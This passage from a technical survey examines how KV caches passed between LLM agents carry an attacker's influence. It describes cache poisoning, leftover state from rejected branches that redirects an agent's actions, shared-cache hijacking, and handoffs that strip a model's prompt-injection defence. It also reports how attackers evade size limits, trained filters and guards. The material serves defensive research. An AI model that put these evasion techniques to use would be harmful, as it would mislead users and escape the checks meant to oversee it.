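Moving the page to the end may also increase its influence on what comes next. Jin and colleagues tested an extra instruction in a long document. The agent that received the cache followed the instruction every time when it was at the end, 88.9% of the time when it was at the beginning, and even less often when it was in the middle.

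## Influence that remains after the attacker's text is removed

Labels on cache entries are worth keeping only if untrusted entries can still change what an agent does after the text they were computed from is removed. Between June and October 2026, several research groups removed a passage's text but kept some or all of the cache computed from it, and the passage often still affected the model's output.

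### Two caches for the same words

Suppose agent A's software discards the cache entries for positions 1 to 9 and hands agent B only those for A's notes, at positions 10 to 12. B gets the request separately, as text, and receives no text from the page. Even if A writes the same three words whatever the page contains, the cache entries for those words still depend on the page, because A attended to the page's text at positions 6 to 9 while computing them.

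Zhu, Jung and Szyller (2026), in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks via Reused KV Cache of Reasoning*, distinguish two caches for a passage like this. The conditioned cache holds the entries that a model computes for the passage after reading some earlier text. The plain cache holds the entries that it computes for the same passage alone. Write $S$ for the passage and $R$ for the earlier text. Once the software has rotated the keys to the same positions, the difference is

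$$\Delta_S = C(S \mid R) - C(S)$$

The difference is zero in the first layer and normally nonzero in the other 35. The three notes have 3 × 36 = 108 entries, and 3 × 35 = 105 of them can vary with the page even though the wording of the notes stays the same.

If the page can change which words A writes, switching to the plain cache removes only part of the page's influence, because recomputing the entries for those words doesn't change the words themselves. The plain cache also lacks harmless context such as the request, so $\Delta_S$ mixes the page's influence with that of everything else A read before writing.

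A tracker that checks only the visible text would find A's three words and label the state T. The text rule in FIDES would label the notes U, because a model wrote them after reading the page. But that rule fails for trusted words that follow the page. In the full handoff, for example, the text of B's instructions is T, although most of their entries are U.

### How later entries keep a deleted passage's effect

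Li (2026), in *Models Take Notes at Prefill*, offers an explanation for why removing a passage's own entries can have so little effect. Li gave models a rule, for example that an agent may cancel an order only if its status is "pending", and a field stating the status. After a model had read everything, Li changed the status and replaced part of the cache with entries computed for the new status. A score of 0 means the model still decided by the old status, and 1 means it fully switched to the new one.

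On Llama-3.1-8B, replacing only the field's own entries had almost no effect (a score of −0.028), while replacing everything after the field scored 1.0. On Mistral-7B, replacing the field's own entries scored 0.137. The models had apparently worked out the decision during prefill and stored it in the entries of later tokens, especially punctuation and line breaks. Swapping the eight most influential of these positions transferred 74 to 79% of the decision, while swapping eight random ones transferred at most 3.5%. When Li kept the field the same but changed the rule to reverse the decision, the later entries carried the reversed decision, so they hold a conclusion in addition to any copy of the field.

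The effect has limits. When an 8-billion-parameter model wrote out its reasoning before deciding, it read the field again, and replacing the field's entries was enough. The pattern was also less clear in tasks close to copying a value word for word. In the payment example, B mostly copies, so the page's leftover effect may be weaker on the digits of an account number than on a choice between two accounts.

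In *KVEraser*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether deleting cache entries could stop an attack. They used 100 cases in which a malicious file in the context had led Qwen3-8B to choose the attacker's tool instead of the right one. After they deleted the file's entries and moved the later ones up to close the gap, the model still chose wrongly in 72 cases, including 53 in which it chose the attacker's tool. The other 19 errors look more like damage from the deletion. Leaving the cache alone and telling the model to ignore the file worked better, but the model still chose the attacker's tool in 38 cases and made no other errors.

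A second test in *KVEraser* suggests that wrong answers after a deletion can come from damage rather than leftover influence. The context contained two different numbers for the same name, and the software deleted the first. Llama-3.1-8B then gave exactly the second number in at most 3% of cases, compared with 100% after a full recomputation. When the researchers inspected such errors by hand, most answers contained the right number plus others that matched neither original.

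Li and colleagues' method replaces the deleted entries with trained ones that counteract the file's effect on the rest of the cache. It reduced the errors from 72 to 14, and all 14 involved the attacker's tool. However, the later entries are unchanged, and the system computes the replacements from the malicious file, so a sound tracker would label both U.

### A rejected branch that stays in the cache

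The text and the cache can also stop matching during ordinary operation. Many agent programs can explore a step, reject it and roll back. The application deletes the rejected branch from its transcript, but if the session keeps its cache to save time, the model continues from a state that still includes the branch. *Aborted but Not Forgotten*, by Guijia Zhang and Harry Yang, measures the effects this can have.

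In the main experiment, an agent has to deliver a confidential report, and its instructions allow only one recipient, the finance desk. In one branch, a document, a tool result or a user's message names a recipient controlled by the attacker. The application then rejects and removes that branch, and tells the agent to choose the recipient and deliver the report.

Zhang and Yang run this last step twice, once from the retained cache and once from a cache rebuilt from the transcript without the branch. In both runs the model reads the same new tokens, which don't include the attacker's name. Zhang and Yang call this a same-token, different-cache audit. It is a two-run noninterference test in the purge form, since it compares a run that had the branch with one that never did. With greedy decoding, any difference in the recipient must come from the cache.

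The experiment covered 63 cells, combining three sources for the attacker's text, three degrees of insistence and seven models. The agent sent the report to the attacker in 25 cells with the retained cache and in none with the rebuilt cache. In a further run, the branch stayed in the text, and the outcome matched the retained cache in all 63 cells, so deleting the text without rebuilding the cache had prevented nothing. The attacker's text didn't need to contain a command, since a neutral mention of the recipient worked in 7 of 21 cells, compared with 10 of 21 for an explicit order.

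Purging the branch also shortens the context, which could change the action by itself. Zhang and Yang therefore kept the branch and overwrote only the attacker's name, using the same number of neutral tokens. In this equal-length form of the test, all 25 action changes disappeared, which shows that the name caused them.

The models differed greatly. The table shows how many of nine actions changed. The third column gives results with a standing instruction to ignore anything from a rejected branch, and the last column gives results from a separate test in which the agent could pay only approved recipients.

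| Model | Report sent to the attacker | With the instruction | Payment changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini (3.8B) | 9 | 2 | 9 |
| GLM-4-9B | 9 | 9 | 8 |
| Granite-3.3-8B | 6 | 2 | 9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 0 | 0 | – |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 0 | 0 | – |

Larger models weren't always more resistant. Qwen3-30B-A3B, a larger model that uses about 3 billion of its parameters for each token, failed in all nine cells of a separate run. The result also held with sampling at a temperature of 0.7, which makes the choice of tokens fairly random. Phi-3.5-mini sent the report to the attacker in 178 of 180 runs with the retained cache and in none with the rebuilt one.

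The experiment convincingly shows that the cache alone can carry the influence. However, all 63 cells come from one scenario that the researchers wrote themselves, so the result of 25 out of 63 can't be used to estimate how often this would happen in practice.

The experiment differs from the handoff of three notes in that the retained cache still contains the branch's own entries, so the model can attend directly to the attacker's name. In the payment example, this is like deleting the page from the transcript but still handing over all twelve positions. The experiment therefore doesn't measure how much influence the entries computed after the branch would carry on their own.

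Because the branch came last, undoing it is easy. Zhang and Yang tested three ways to restore the cache:

- rebuild it from the remaining transcript,
- crop it to its length before the branch, or
- load a copy saved before the branch.

All three stopped every attack in the 36 cells with the four susceptible models, and they affect only the session concerned. For a server with 64 users, the researchers estimate that rebuilding one session's cache would add about 0.1 seconds of delay, compared with 6.5 seconds for clearing everyone's. Cropping is exact here, as it is for positions 1 to 5, but it can't remove a page from the middle of a context while keeping what follows.

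### A wrong state and a wrong action

Three of the seven models never sent the report to the attacker, although their retained caches contained the rejected branch just as the others' did. Zhang and Yang therefore separate a violation in the state from a violation in the action. Write $H$ for the transcript after the rollback, $\kappa(H)$ for the cache that the model would compute from it afresh, $K$ for the cache actually in use, and $f(K,x)$ for the action after further input $x$. The two requirements are

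$$\text{state: } K = \kappa(H) \qquad\qquad \text{action: } f(K,x) = f(\kappa(H),x) \;\text{ for every } x$$

If the state is right, the action is right for every input, because the model starts from the same numbers as if the attacker's text had never been there. But a right action doesn't prove that the state is right. The resistant models took the right action in every tested case despite having the wrong state, though a different prompt might have led to a wrong action.

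The state requirement is useful because software can check it during a single run, provided that the software records which text the model had read when it computed each cache entry. Tests can show that an agent violates the action requirement, but not that it satisfies it. A tracker that enforces the state requirement also enforces the action requirement, without having to predict the model's behaviour. In this experiment, the tracker would have raised an alarm in all 63 cells, including the 38 in which the agent did nothing wrong.

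Servers that match caches on the full prefix don't have this problem. vLLM's *prefix caching*, for example, identifies each block of tokens by a hash (a short fingerprint) of the block's tokens and the previous block's hash, so two blocks match only if all the text before them matches too. Once the application removes the branch from its request, the server no longer finds the branch's entries. With this kind of cache, the entries used depend only on the visible text, so labels on that text are sufficient.

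The exposed systems keep a cache and add new tokens after it. The documentation for Hugging Face's Transformers library describes this as a way to continue a conversation, and Zhang and Yang used the library to reproduce the failure without altering any cache entries. They also used the rollback function of LangGraph, a framework for building agents, with a retained cache. LangGraph restored the transcript correctly in every case, but its guarantees do not cover the cache, and the agent still sent the report to the attacker in 25 of 45 cells. An agent that continues from another agent's cache is exposed in the same way because it uses the entries it receives without checking them against a text.

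### Stored answers with misleading reasoning behind them

Some experimental systems save the caches of earlier answers and reuse them when a similar question comes up. Zhu and colleagues study a design that keeps the entries of the final response and drops those of the reasoning before it, so it stores a conditioned cache. The attacker is an ordinary user who can only chat with the model. They lead it to produce misleading reasoning followed by a response that looks normal, aiming to cause a particular wrong answer when someone else asks a question later.

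The table shows how often this succeeded, in percent. The first number in each pair is for an attacker who knows the later question exactly and whose stored entry the system reuses. The second is for a new question in the same group, for which the system retrieves the three most similar entries.

| Model | Science questions (GPQA) | Short programs (MBPP) | Longer programs (BigCodeBench) |
|---|---|---|---|
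| Gemma-2-9B | 73 / 24 | 57 / 44 | 61 / 28 |
| GLM-4-9B | 79 / 22 | 71 / 46 | 77 / 16 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 46 / 20 | 40 / 37 | 67 / 22 |

These rates overstate the effect of the leftover state, because the stored response contains the wrong answer and the model may copy it. On the science questions, the model also sometimes picks the attacker's option with no stored cache.

The plain cache contains the same words as the conditioned cache but without the reasoning's influence, so comparing the two helps separate the effect of the words from that of the leftover state. In all nine combinations of model and dataset, the conditioned cache produced the attacker's answer more often, and the gap was especially large for programs. So the words have an effect of their own, and the leftover state adds to it. When Zhu and colleagues used misleading reasoning but didn't constrain the response that followed,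 the success rate fell to between 0 and 29%, which suggests that the state is rarely enough when the kept words don't help.

The plain cache is still an imperfect control. Any earlier text changes a passage's entries, so part of the gap could come from the presence of earlier text rather than its content. Zhu and colleagues addressed this in an additional experiment on Qwen2.5-7B. They wrote pairs of earlier texts that had the same length and differed only in which of two answers they named, while the kept passage named neither. They computed the passage's entries after each text, added or subtracted the difference from the passage's current entries, and measured the odds the model gave to the two answers.

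In 83 of 96 pairs, the odds moved towards the answer named in the deleted text. The average shift in log-odds was 0.681, which roughly doubles the odds, and the median was 0.340, which multiplies them by 1.4. The leftover state can therefore shift the model's preference towards a specific answer, although the experiment didn't have the model write answers. Under probabilistic noninterference, even a small shift of this kind is a violation.

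A widely used prompt injection detector flagged only 1% of the stored responses. This is weaker evidence that the responses are hard to detect than it seems, because the detector was given only the response and looks for malicious instructions, whereas the danger here was a wrong answer. Checking whether the answers were correct might have caught many more.

### An unchanged passage with a hidden history

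*HijackKV* describes an attack on a server that shares caches among users and reuses a passage's entries wherever the passage recurs, regardless of what came before it. The attacker submits a request that places text of their choice before a common passage, such as a company's list of frequently asked questions, and the server stores the passage's entries. When another user's request contains the same passage, the server loads those entries. The words that remain can't explain the attack's effect, because the second user's request contains nothing written by the attacker and the context supplied with the question includes the right answer.

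The tests used 200 questions from each of four datasets, with the attacker's entries covering 30% of the context. When the attacker had a copy of the target model to prepare on, Llama-3.1-8B, Ministral-8B and Qwen3-8B gave the attacker's chosen wrong answer in 90 to 100% of cases. Attacks prepared on Llama-3.1-8B and used against six other models produced the chosen answer in 9 to 46% of cases, depending on the model and the server's settings.

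Reusing cache entries in a new context causes errors even without an attacker. On one dataset, it lowered Llama's accuracy from 73% to 58%. But accidental errors would not produce the attacker's chosen answer so reliably. Random text of the same length placed before the passage never produced that answer, and a simple instruction produced it in 17.5% of cases.

A text detector would find none of the attacker's text in the victim's request. Defences that work on the cache did little better. Two methods that delete suspicious entries still let the attack succeed 79% of the time after removing half the cache. One deletes entries that receive little attention, but the harmful entries received a lot. The other looks for entries that trigger particular sensitive neurons, but the harmful entries did not trigger them.

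Servers of this kind often recompute a small share of the reused entries to keep answers accurate. The attack still succeeded in 75 to 100% of cases when 10% of the entries were recomputed and, on one dataset and one model, in 31 to 49% when half were. A sound label would stay U throughout, because a recomputed entry takes on the attacker's influence again if the model attends to old entries while computing it.

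The attack works only if the attacker's version of a passage enters the shared store before an ordinary user's version, which is harder for popular passages. The server must also store entries conditioned on the text that preceded them. If it computes each document's cache separately, another user's earlier text never affects the document's entries.

### Where the label has to be attached

The table compares labels based on the remaining text with those that the entry rule would assign.

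| Case | Text that remains | Label from the text | Label on the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected branch | Instructions and task | T | U |
| Stored answer | The model's response | T or U, depending on the rule | U |
| Shared passage | A document from a trusted source | T | U |

Labels on text clearly fail in the first and third cases. In the second, a tracker like FIDES would label the response U, because the model wrote it in a conversation with untrusted input. That label would help only if the system saved it with the response. A tracker that checked only the stored words would let the response through.

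Labels on the state would have caught all three cases. None of the experiments tracked such labels, so this conclusion follows from the rule and not from a measurement. In every case, the model computed some of the entries in use after reading the attacker's text, and the rule labels those entries U however harmless the remaining words look. A check of the labels before the delivery or payment would then have blocked it.

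For the shared passage, a set of writers works better as a label than T or U. The stored entries would have the label {company, other user}. Under a policy that accepts only the company and the current user, the server would reject them and compute the passage again. It would also reject entries that followed another user's harmless text, and so lose much of the speed that this kind of sharing is meant to provide.

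The label also has to remain after the text is deleted. If an application stores the label with the message, deleting the message deletes the label too but leaves the cache entries in place. In a handoff, agent B can't infer the label from the words at positions 10 to 12, so it has to rely on what A's software reports.

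## Authentic caches that still carry an attacker's influence

Agent B relies on A's software to label the cache correctly, so it makes sense for A to sign what it sends. With a valid signature, B can confirm that the cache and its labels came from A and were not changed in transit, but not whether an attacker influenced the web page A read.

### Origin, alteration and influence

People use the word "provenance" for the answers to three different questions about a cache:

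- Who produced it?
- Has anyone changed it since?
- Whose data could have influenced its contents?

The answers can vary independently, as four versions of the payment example show.

| What happened | Did A produce it? | Is it unchanged? | Who else could have influenced it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A read a hostile page and sent all twelve positions | Yes | Yes | The page's author |
| A sent only positions 1–5, and a stranger altered them on the way | Yes, originally | No | The stranger |
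| An unknown machine computed positions 1–5 correctly from the same text | No | Yes | Nobody |
| A stranger replayed the full cache of last week's payment | Yes | Yes | The author of last week's page |

A signature answers the first two questions. Write $C(x,p)$ for the cache that A computes from the trusted text $x$ and the page $p$, and $\mathrm{MAC}_k$ for a message authentication code with the secret key $k$. An honest A attaches the code to whatever it computed, so B's check succeeds whichever page A read:

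$$\mathrm{check}_k\big(C(x,p),\ \mathrm{MAC}_k(C(x,p))\big) = \text{valid} \qquad \text{for every page } p$$

In a two-run test of noninterference, both caches would pass, even if one led B to pay the attacker.

(Strictly, a message authentication code isn't a signature. Both sides hold the same key, so B could have produced the code itself. With a public-key signature, only A can sign, which matters if A and B later disagree about who sent what. Neither covers influence.)

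### Specialists who send a statement and a cache

Brito and Baquero measured the benefits and dangers of full-cache handoffs in their team of specialist agents and a coordinator. A planner notes what evidence a question requires. Several specialists then receive the question and a set of shared facts, while other facts go to only one specialist each. Each specialist takes five latent steps before sending its cache and a readable statement. A verifier can read the statements and exclude a specialist, but it can't inspect the caches. In the text version, the coordinator receives only the statements.

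The main test used 65 problems from HiddenBench, a benchmark that splits the decisive facts among participants. With Qwen3-4B, the team answered 23.1% correctly with text and 33.8% with caches. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −1.5 to +23.1 percentage points, so this result alone is weak evidence. With Qwen3-8B, switching from text to caches raised accuracy from 26.2% to 41.5%. On 7,405 questions from HotPotQA, which require combining facts from several documents, accuracy rose from 24.4% to 45.0% with Qwen3-4B and from 37.8% to 52.8% with Qwen3-8B. The gain seems real, although some of it may arise because a short text statement can hold little information.

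Brito and Baquero also reran the problems with every combination of specialists. The full team got 21 right using caches, and in 10 of those, removing just one specialist could make the answer wrong, so the coordinator was evidently using the contents of individual caches. The text team showed a similar dependence in 7 of its 16 correct answers, so the test doesn't show that caches make a team much more reliant on one member.

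Next, they compromised one specialist per problem. The table gives the share of correct answers with Qwen3-4B. It has two figures for crude corruption because they damaged the entries of the specialist's latent steps in two different ways.

| Compromised specialist | No defence | Check of the statements | Limit on the size of entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.3% | – | – |
| Argues for a wrong answer | 23.1% | 20.0% | – |
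| Sends crudely corrupted entries | 0%, 0% | 15.4%, 13.8% | 33.8%, 38.5% |
| Sends harmful entries of normal size | 7.7% | – | 7.7% |

The verifier did little better than chance at judging the specialists' statements. It rejected 33 of 65 specialists that argued for a wrong answer and 89 of 188 honest ones, which made the team's answers worse. It had no evidence of a corrupt cache when the statement was still plausible.

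The size limit rejects at most one specialist, and only if its keys are more than 1.25 times the typical size among its peers. It caught every crude corruption, including all 7,405 of each kind on HotPotQA, and rejected no honest specialist. However, Brito and Baquero set the limit after seeing these attacks. An attacker who kept the entries at a normal size evaded it in all 65 problems. On 100 HotPotQA questions, the same kind of attack cut accuracy from 47.0% to 16.0%, again without a rejection. This attacker needed the coordinator's weights and had to work on each problem separately. Alterations prepared on other problems also evaded the limit but did much less harm.

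A trained filter that scored each specialist's cache and discarded the most suspicious also failed. Once the attacker took the filter into account, the filter rejected none of the 65 malicious caches, and the team answered 9.2% of questions correctly. Discarding specialists at random at the same rate gave 10.8%.

These failures have a common cause. A specialist's cache is supposed to be unusual, because the specialist read facts that no other agent has read. A filter has to tell this legitimate difference from a malicious one without knowing what the specialist should have computed.

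### Harmful entries without any hostile text

In *Out of Sight, Not Out of Mind*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) first ran a LatentMAS team of four agents with text that misled it. They then altered the internal state of clean runs to reproduce the effect without putting hostile text into any agent's context. This differs from leftover influence from deleted text, where an attacker's words had been in the context at some point.

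On school mathematics problems, the unaltered team scored 87.0%. With one method of deriving the alterations, changing both keys and values in a handoff reduced this to 47.2% on average. Changing an agent's own hidden states did less damage, with scores between 69.3% and 87.3%. Random changes of the same size in the same places did 18.8 percentage points less damage on average, so the harm came from the specific change and not from disturbance in general. On new problems, the altered handoffs kept 92% of their effect.

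The 47.2% comes from the most harmful settings a search found. Across all valid settings tried for altering both keys and values, the median score was 81.0%, only a little below normal.

The attacker in this study needs access to the machines that run the agents or carry their caches. The taint-tracking rule for labelling entries is valid only if the model computed them as designed. If someone overwrites a trusted entry afterwards, the entry keeps its label T and every word in the context is still trusted. A tracker's labels are therefore reliable only if the cache is protected against alteration.

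Wang and colleagues also tested a detector that compares the size of each layer's state with its size in clean runs. At a false-alarm rate of about 4%, it caught 84.9% of the weakest changes to both keys and values, but only 26.4% of the weakest changes to values alone. Stronger changes were easier to catch. The attacks were not designed to evade the detector, and Brito and Baquero's experience with their size limit suggests that a well-equipped attacker might be able to evade it.

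### What the signed manifest covers

Brito and Baquero got their best results by giving up on judging the contents. Their software writes a manifest, a short record that contains

- the identities of the specialist, the session and the model,
- a hash of the readable statement,
- the shape and format of the cache, and
- a hash of all the numbers in it.

The specialist's side computes a message authentication code over the manifest, and the coordinator's side checks it before using the cache. The check accepted all 774 honest caches and rejected all 295 altered ones.

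Those totals are less informative than they look, because the earlier runs had not stored complete caches and the large test could only compare recorded descriptions of them. Only a few smaller tests used actual cache values, and in those the check rejected a change to a single value, a wrong session and a wrong key. A sound cryptographic check should also score perfectly, so the perfect scores mainly confirm that the software works.

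The best response to a failed check is less clear. On HiddenBench, ignoring the specialist gave 33.8% correct answers, while falling back on its readable statement gave 18.5%. On the 100 HotPotQA questions, the two approaches were almost equal, at 45.0% and 46.0%.

The check can't stop a compromised specialist because the specialist computes its cache before signing it, so the hash correctly matches a cache that is already harmful. Keeping the key in secure hardware would prevent an attacker from copying it, but the hardware would still sign whatever the specialist's software submitted. Brito and Baquero say explicitly that their manifest doesn't cover this case. All the attacks in the table above come from a compromised specialist, so they would all pass the check.

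### KVMARK: a keyed pattern inside the numbers

Beheshti and Xu designed KVMARK partly to close the gap that the manifest leaves. Their method adds a faint pattern to the cache itself. In each layer, a secret key selects 16 of the 128 components of the values, and another 16 of the keys. For each position and attention head, it also generates a sign $\sigma$, either +1 or −1, for every selected component. With $v$ for the original number and $\alpha$ for the strength of the mark,

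$$\tilde v = v + \alpha\sigma, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \sigma\tilde v = \sigma v + \alpha$$

because $\sigma^2 = 1$. Someone who knows the signs can multiply by them and average over many numbers. The terms $\sigma v$ then largely cancel, and $\alpha$ remains. Without the key, the signs look random.

The check turns this into a score and accepts a cache if the score exceeds 0.01. In 1,500 handoffs between four agents running Qwen3-4B, the lowest score with the right key was 0.291 and the highest with a wrong key was 0.007. The mark had no measurable effect on accuracy. KVMARK is thus a reliable test of origin, at least for caches that nobody has altered.

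The check is much weaker as a test of alteration. Beheshti and Xu report "100% detection" under attack, but this means the check still found the mark in the altered cache, so the cache passes under their own rule. The table shows average scores and the share of mathematics problems that the team then solved. The targeted alterations use one of Wang and colleagues' attacks.

| Change to the cache | Score | Problems solved |
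|---|---|---|
| None | 0.307 | 92.4% |
| Rounding to 8 bits | 0.296 | 93.0% |
| Targeted alteration, moderate | 0.306 | 86.8% |
| Targeted alteration, stronger | 0.302 | 1.4% |
| Heavy noise in keys and values | 0.036 | 1.0% |

Every row is above 0.01. Raising the threshold wouldn't solve the problem, since harmless rounding lowers the average score more than an alteration that ruins nearly every answer does. Scores for individual layers are more sensitive. In one test they flagged all 17 altered layers and none of the other 19, but that test compared averages over 500 problems with averages from the unaltered caches, which a real verifier doesn't have. A message authentication code detects any change, so it also rejects a cache that somebody rounded for good reasons.

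KVMARK can also tie the secret key to the user's query, which reduced the number of replayed caches that passed from all 500 to one. Because each agent in a chain adds to the cache it received, a later check can look for the marks of earlier agents. When the second agent replaced its input with its own content, the first agent's mark was found in only 3 of 500 cases. The check therefore catches one kind of compromised agent that the manifest does not detect.

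Beheshti and Xu acknowledge that an agent remains undetectable if it keeps its input, adds harmful content and marks the result correctly. In the payment example, the key would depend on A's role and perhaps on the user's request, but never on the page, so every page would lead to a validly marked cache.

### Shared caches and the settings that produced them

In *Preserving Provenance in Shared KV Caches for LLM Serving*, Song, Cao and colleagues (2026) address a narrower part of the origin question: which version of the model computed a cache, and who may reuse it. Many installations keep caches in a store that several machines share. The software looks up a cache by its text and often ignores the settings used to compute it. One such setting is the adapter, a small set of extra weights that specialises a model for a task. Two machines with different adapters compute different entries for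 the same words, but the store may treat them as interchangeable.

Loading another model's cache can cause errors even without an attacker. In one test, a model that judged short film reviews fell from 94% to 64% accuracy when it loaded cache entries from another adapter. The researchers had trained the two adapters to give opposite answers, so this is close to a worst case. When the two machines sharing a cache stored numbers in different formats, accuracy on reasoning tasks fell to zero.

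Song and colleagues' remedy is a "provenance contract" for the lookup key. Write $c$ for the settings and $KV(x,c)$ for the cache of text $x$ under them. For all texts and settings, the contract requires

$$KV(x,c_1) \ne KV(x,c_2) \;\Longrightarrow\; \mathrm{Key}(x,c_1) \ne \mathrm{Key}(x,c_2)$$

and it requires different keys whenever two requests may not share a cache. The implementation covers five settings: the adapter, the precision of the weights, their version, the number format of the cache, and a "salt", a value that keeps customers apart. It eliminated wrong reuse in every tested case. Any delay was too small to measure reliably, but storage grew in proportion to the number of different settings in use, from 214 MB for one to 856 MB for four.

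The contract covers only the settings that engineers have declared. Song and colleagues provide a test that finds omitted settings, but someone has to propose each candidate setting first. Their analysis of wrong answers also assumes that there is no attacker.

A cache that satisfies the contract is the correct cache for its text under the right settings. This supports the state requirement from the rollback experiments, which compares the cache in use with a freshly computed one. It also makes labels on text more dependable wherever a server matches the full prefix. But if the text includes a hostile page, that page has influenced even the correct cache.

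Influence could in principle be declared as another item in the contract. Any property can be an item if it has a distinct and stable identifier on all machines, and a set of writers could have one. Requests with different sets of writers would then get separate entries. But the contract doesn't determine the values of its items, so a tracker would still have to identify the writers.

### A trained defence that does not survive the handoff

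*Latent-in-the-Middle* (Baser, Jain and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest example of authentic but harmful caches. All the agents are honest, and the attacker writes only a web page or a document. A main agent delegates reading to a cheaper subagent, which reads the task and the outside content. The subagent's cache returns through a translator of the kind used between different models, and the main agent writes the answer without reading the content itself.

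The main agent ran Meta-SecAlign-8B, a version of Llama-3.1-8B that its developers trained to resist prompt injection by ignoring instructions in outside data. Its input format puts that data and the user's instructions in separate, marked places. The subagent ran Llama-3.2-3B, with no such defense. Baser and colleagues used eight translators and two sets of tests, AlpacaFarm and TaskTracker. In AlpacaFarm, the planted instruction was only to output a harmless word. In TaskTracker, it was to do an unrelated task, such as writing code or answering a harmful question.

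| Model that answers | Source of its cache | AlpacaFarm instructions followed | TaskTracker instructions followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defended 8B | Its own reading | 0.4% | 2.1% |
| Defended 8B | Undefended 3B, translated | 1.9–44.2% | 6.7–20.1% |
| Defended 8B | Undefended 8B, no translation | 31.9% | 19.7% |
| Undefended 8B | Its own reading | 34.7% | 24.8% |

With seven of the eight translators, the defended model followed between 12.5% and 44.2% of the AlpacaFarm instructions. With the eighth, it followed 1.9%, but this wasn't a success for the defence because the model often refused the whole request.

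Baser and colleagues argue that the defence lies mostly in how the model encodes what it reads. When Meta-SecAlign-8B reads a page, it uses the markers that separate instructions from data to compute cache entries that its later layers and later tokens can treat as data. An undefended model processes the same markers but hasn't learned to encode this distinction in its entries. If the defended model answers from the undefended model's cache, it still uses its own weights, but it hasn't separated instructions from data itself, and it attends to entries in which a planted instruction may look like any other.

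The test without a translator is good evidence for this explanation. The model that read the text and the model that answered differed only in defensive training, and the answering model's general test scores stayed about the same. Translation errors therefore can't be the main cause. The test doesn't show which entries hold the distinction, and it covers only one defended model.

Some arrangements remain untested. Engineers could train the translator on the defended model's own caches, or the main agent could encode its instructions itself and receive a cache only for the page, though existing translators don't support the second option. Baser and colleagues doubt that either change would restore the defence, because another model would still encode the page.

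A signature would have been valid in every one of these runs, because the subagent produced the cache and nobody altered it. A translator makes the signature harder to check, because translation changes every number in the cache. Either B has to check the sender's signature before translation and then trust the translator, or the translator has to sign its own output. In further experiments, though, people who supplied the translator's training data could build in a hidden trigger that weakened the main agent's refusals, in many cases without lowering scores on ordinary tests.

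Baser and colleagues also replaced the sender with a public version of the same model from which others had removed the safety training. The receiving model's rate of compliance with harmful requests then rose in all 24 combinations of models and translators, by 16.3 to 45.4 percentage points. A manifest that names the model would reveal the substitution only if the sender named the replacement truthfully.

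### How far the guard reaches

To counter these effects, Baser and colleagues propose HandoffGuard, a small network that corrects each translated key and value before the main agent uses them. They trained it to make the main agent's first 32 tokens match, as closely as possible, the reply that agent gives when it reads the text itself. During training, the cache came partly from the sender without safety training. For a stricter version, they also used inputs they had deliberately disturbed.

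Against that sender, the standard version of the guard reduced Qwen3-32B's compliance with harmful requests from 60.4% to 23.3%, close to the normal rate of 18.8% when the model read the requests itself. The results for the two other model families were also within 4.5 points of normal, and the guard barely reduced general ability.

It did less for prompt injection. The standard version reduced the share of AlpacaFarm instructions that the defended model followed from 29.6% to 10.0%, and the stricter version reduced it to zero. Both did so largely by making the model refuse requests. With the stricter version, it refused 94% of the requests that contained an injection and 18% of those that didn't. The training data contained harmful requests but no injections, and Baser and colleagues suspect that the model refused because the planted instructions resembled harmful requests. An instruction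 that looked like ordinary business, such as a changed account number, might not trigger a refusal.

These refusals are still interference by the page, and the corrected entries keep the label U because the guard computes them from untrusted ones.

An attacker who knows the guard's weights can overcome it. By fine-tuning the sender against the stricter guard, the researchers raised compliance with harmful requests to between 73.3% and 87.5%. The same fine-tuning without access to the guard failed on both model families where they tried it. The guard therefore depends on its weights staying secret, and Baser and colleagues say it can't replace authenticating the sender.

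### What B can conclude from a signed label

None of these systems sends a label that records influence. Adding one to Brito and Baquero's manifest would be simple. The code would then cover the label together with the cache, so nobody on the network could change a U to a T or move a label from one cache to another. B would know that A's software had assigned this label to this cache.

The label's accuracy depends more on A's software than on A's language model. If ordinary code assigns labels based on where the text came from, a hostile page can mislead the model without changing any labels. The 44.2% in Baser and colleagues' test therefore doesn't undermine a label check. The page's entries would be labeled U whether or not the model obeyed it, and a rule that requires a trusted account number would block the payment in both cases. If the model itself decided which text to label trusted,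 the page could influence that decision too.

Software can assign wrong labels even when no attacker controls it. A tracker that checks only the remaining words would mark some of the conditioned caches from the previous experiments as trusted, and A would sign those wrong labels. If an attacker does control A's software, the label is useless because the attacker can sign T for anything.

With sets of writers as labels, B can make its reliance on A explicit. Let $L_A(e)$ be the set that A reports for an entry $e$. B should then use

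$$L_B(e) = \begin{cases} L_A(e) \cup \{A\} & \text{if the signature is valid} \\ \{\text{anyone}\} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A valid signature narrows the list of possible influences on a cache from anyone to A and the sources A names, but A always stays on the list. In a chain of planner, critic and refiner, the list grows to include all three, and any one of them, if compromised, can falsify what it reports about the sources before it. The list also includes any translator that B doesn't control.

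B could reduce its dependence on A by checking some labels itself. If it gets the system prompt and the user's request directly from the operator, it can recompute positions 1 to 5 and compare them with A's entries, allowing for small rounding differences. Doing this every time would make handing over those positions pointless, but occasional checks can still catch a sender that repeatedly falsifies them. If B checks a random 10% of handoffs, the probability that it misses all of twenty falsified ones is $0.9^{20}$, or about 12%. B can't check latent positions this way because they have no text to recompute them from.

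Suppose the signature is valid and B trusts A's software, so B's policy accepts the label {operator, requester, A} on positions 1 to 5. The payment still goes through only if B produces the account number without using positions 6 to 12.

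## Keeping clean and untrusted computation apart

The labels on a cache show which entries the page may have influenced, but with ordinary attention B still reads all of them. To keep the account number clean, the computation that produces it must exclude every untrusted entry. Engineers can block attention from trusted positions to untrusted ones within a single run of the model, or run the model separately on trusted text. Both guarantees come from the structure of the computation, so they hold for any page an attacker could write.

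### A barrier inside attention

In the barrier that Russinovich built, the software marks a passage. In every layer and every attention head, it then stops positions outside the passage from attending to positions inside it. Positions inside can still attend to each other and to earlier text. Write $S$ for the set of positions in the passage. For a position $i$ outside $S$, the attention weights become

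$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{m \le i,\; m \notin S}\exp(q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d})} \;\text{ for } j \notin S, \qquad a_{ij} = 0 \;\text{ for } j \in S$$

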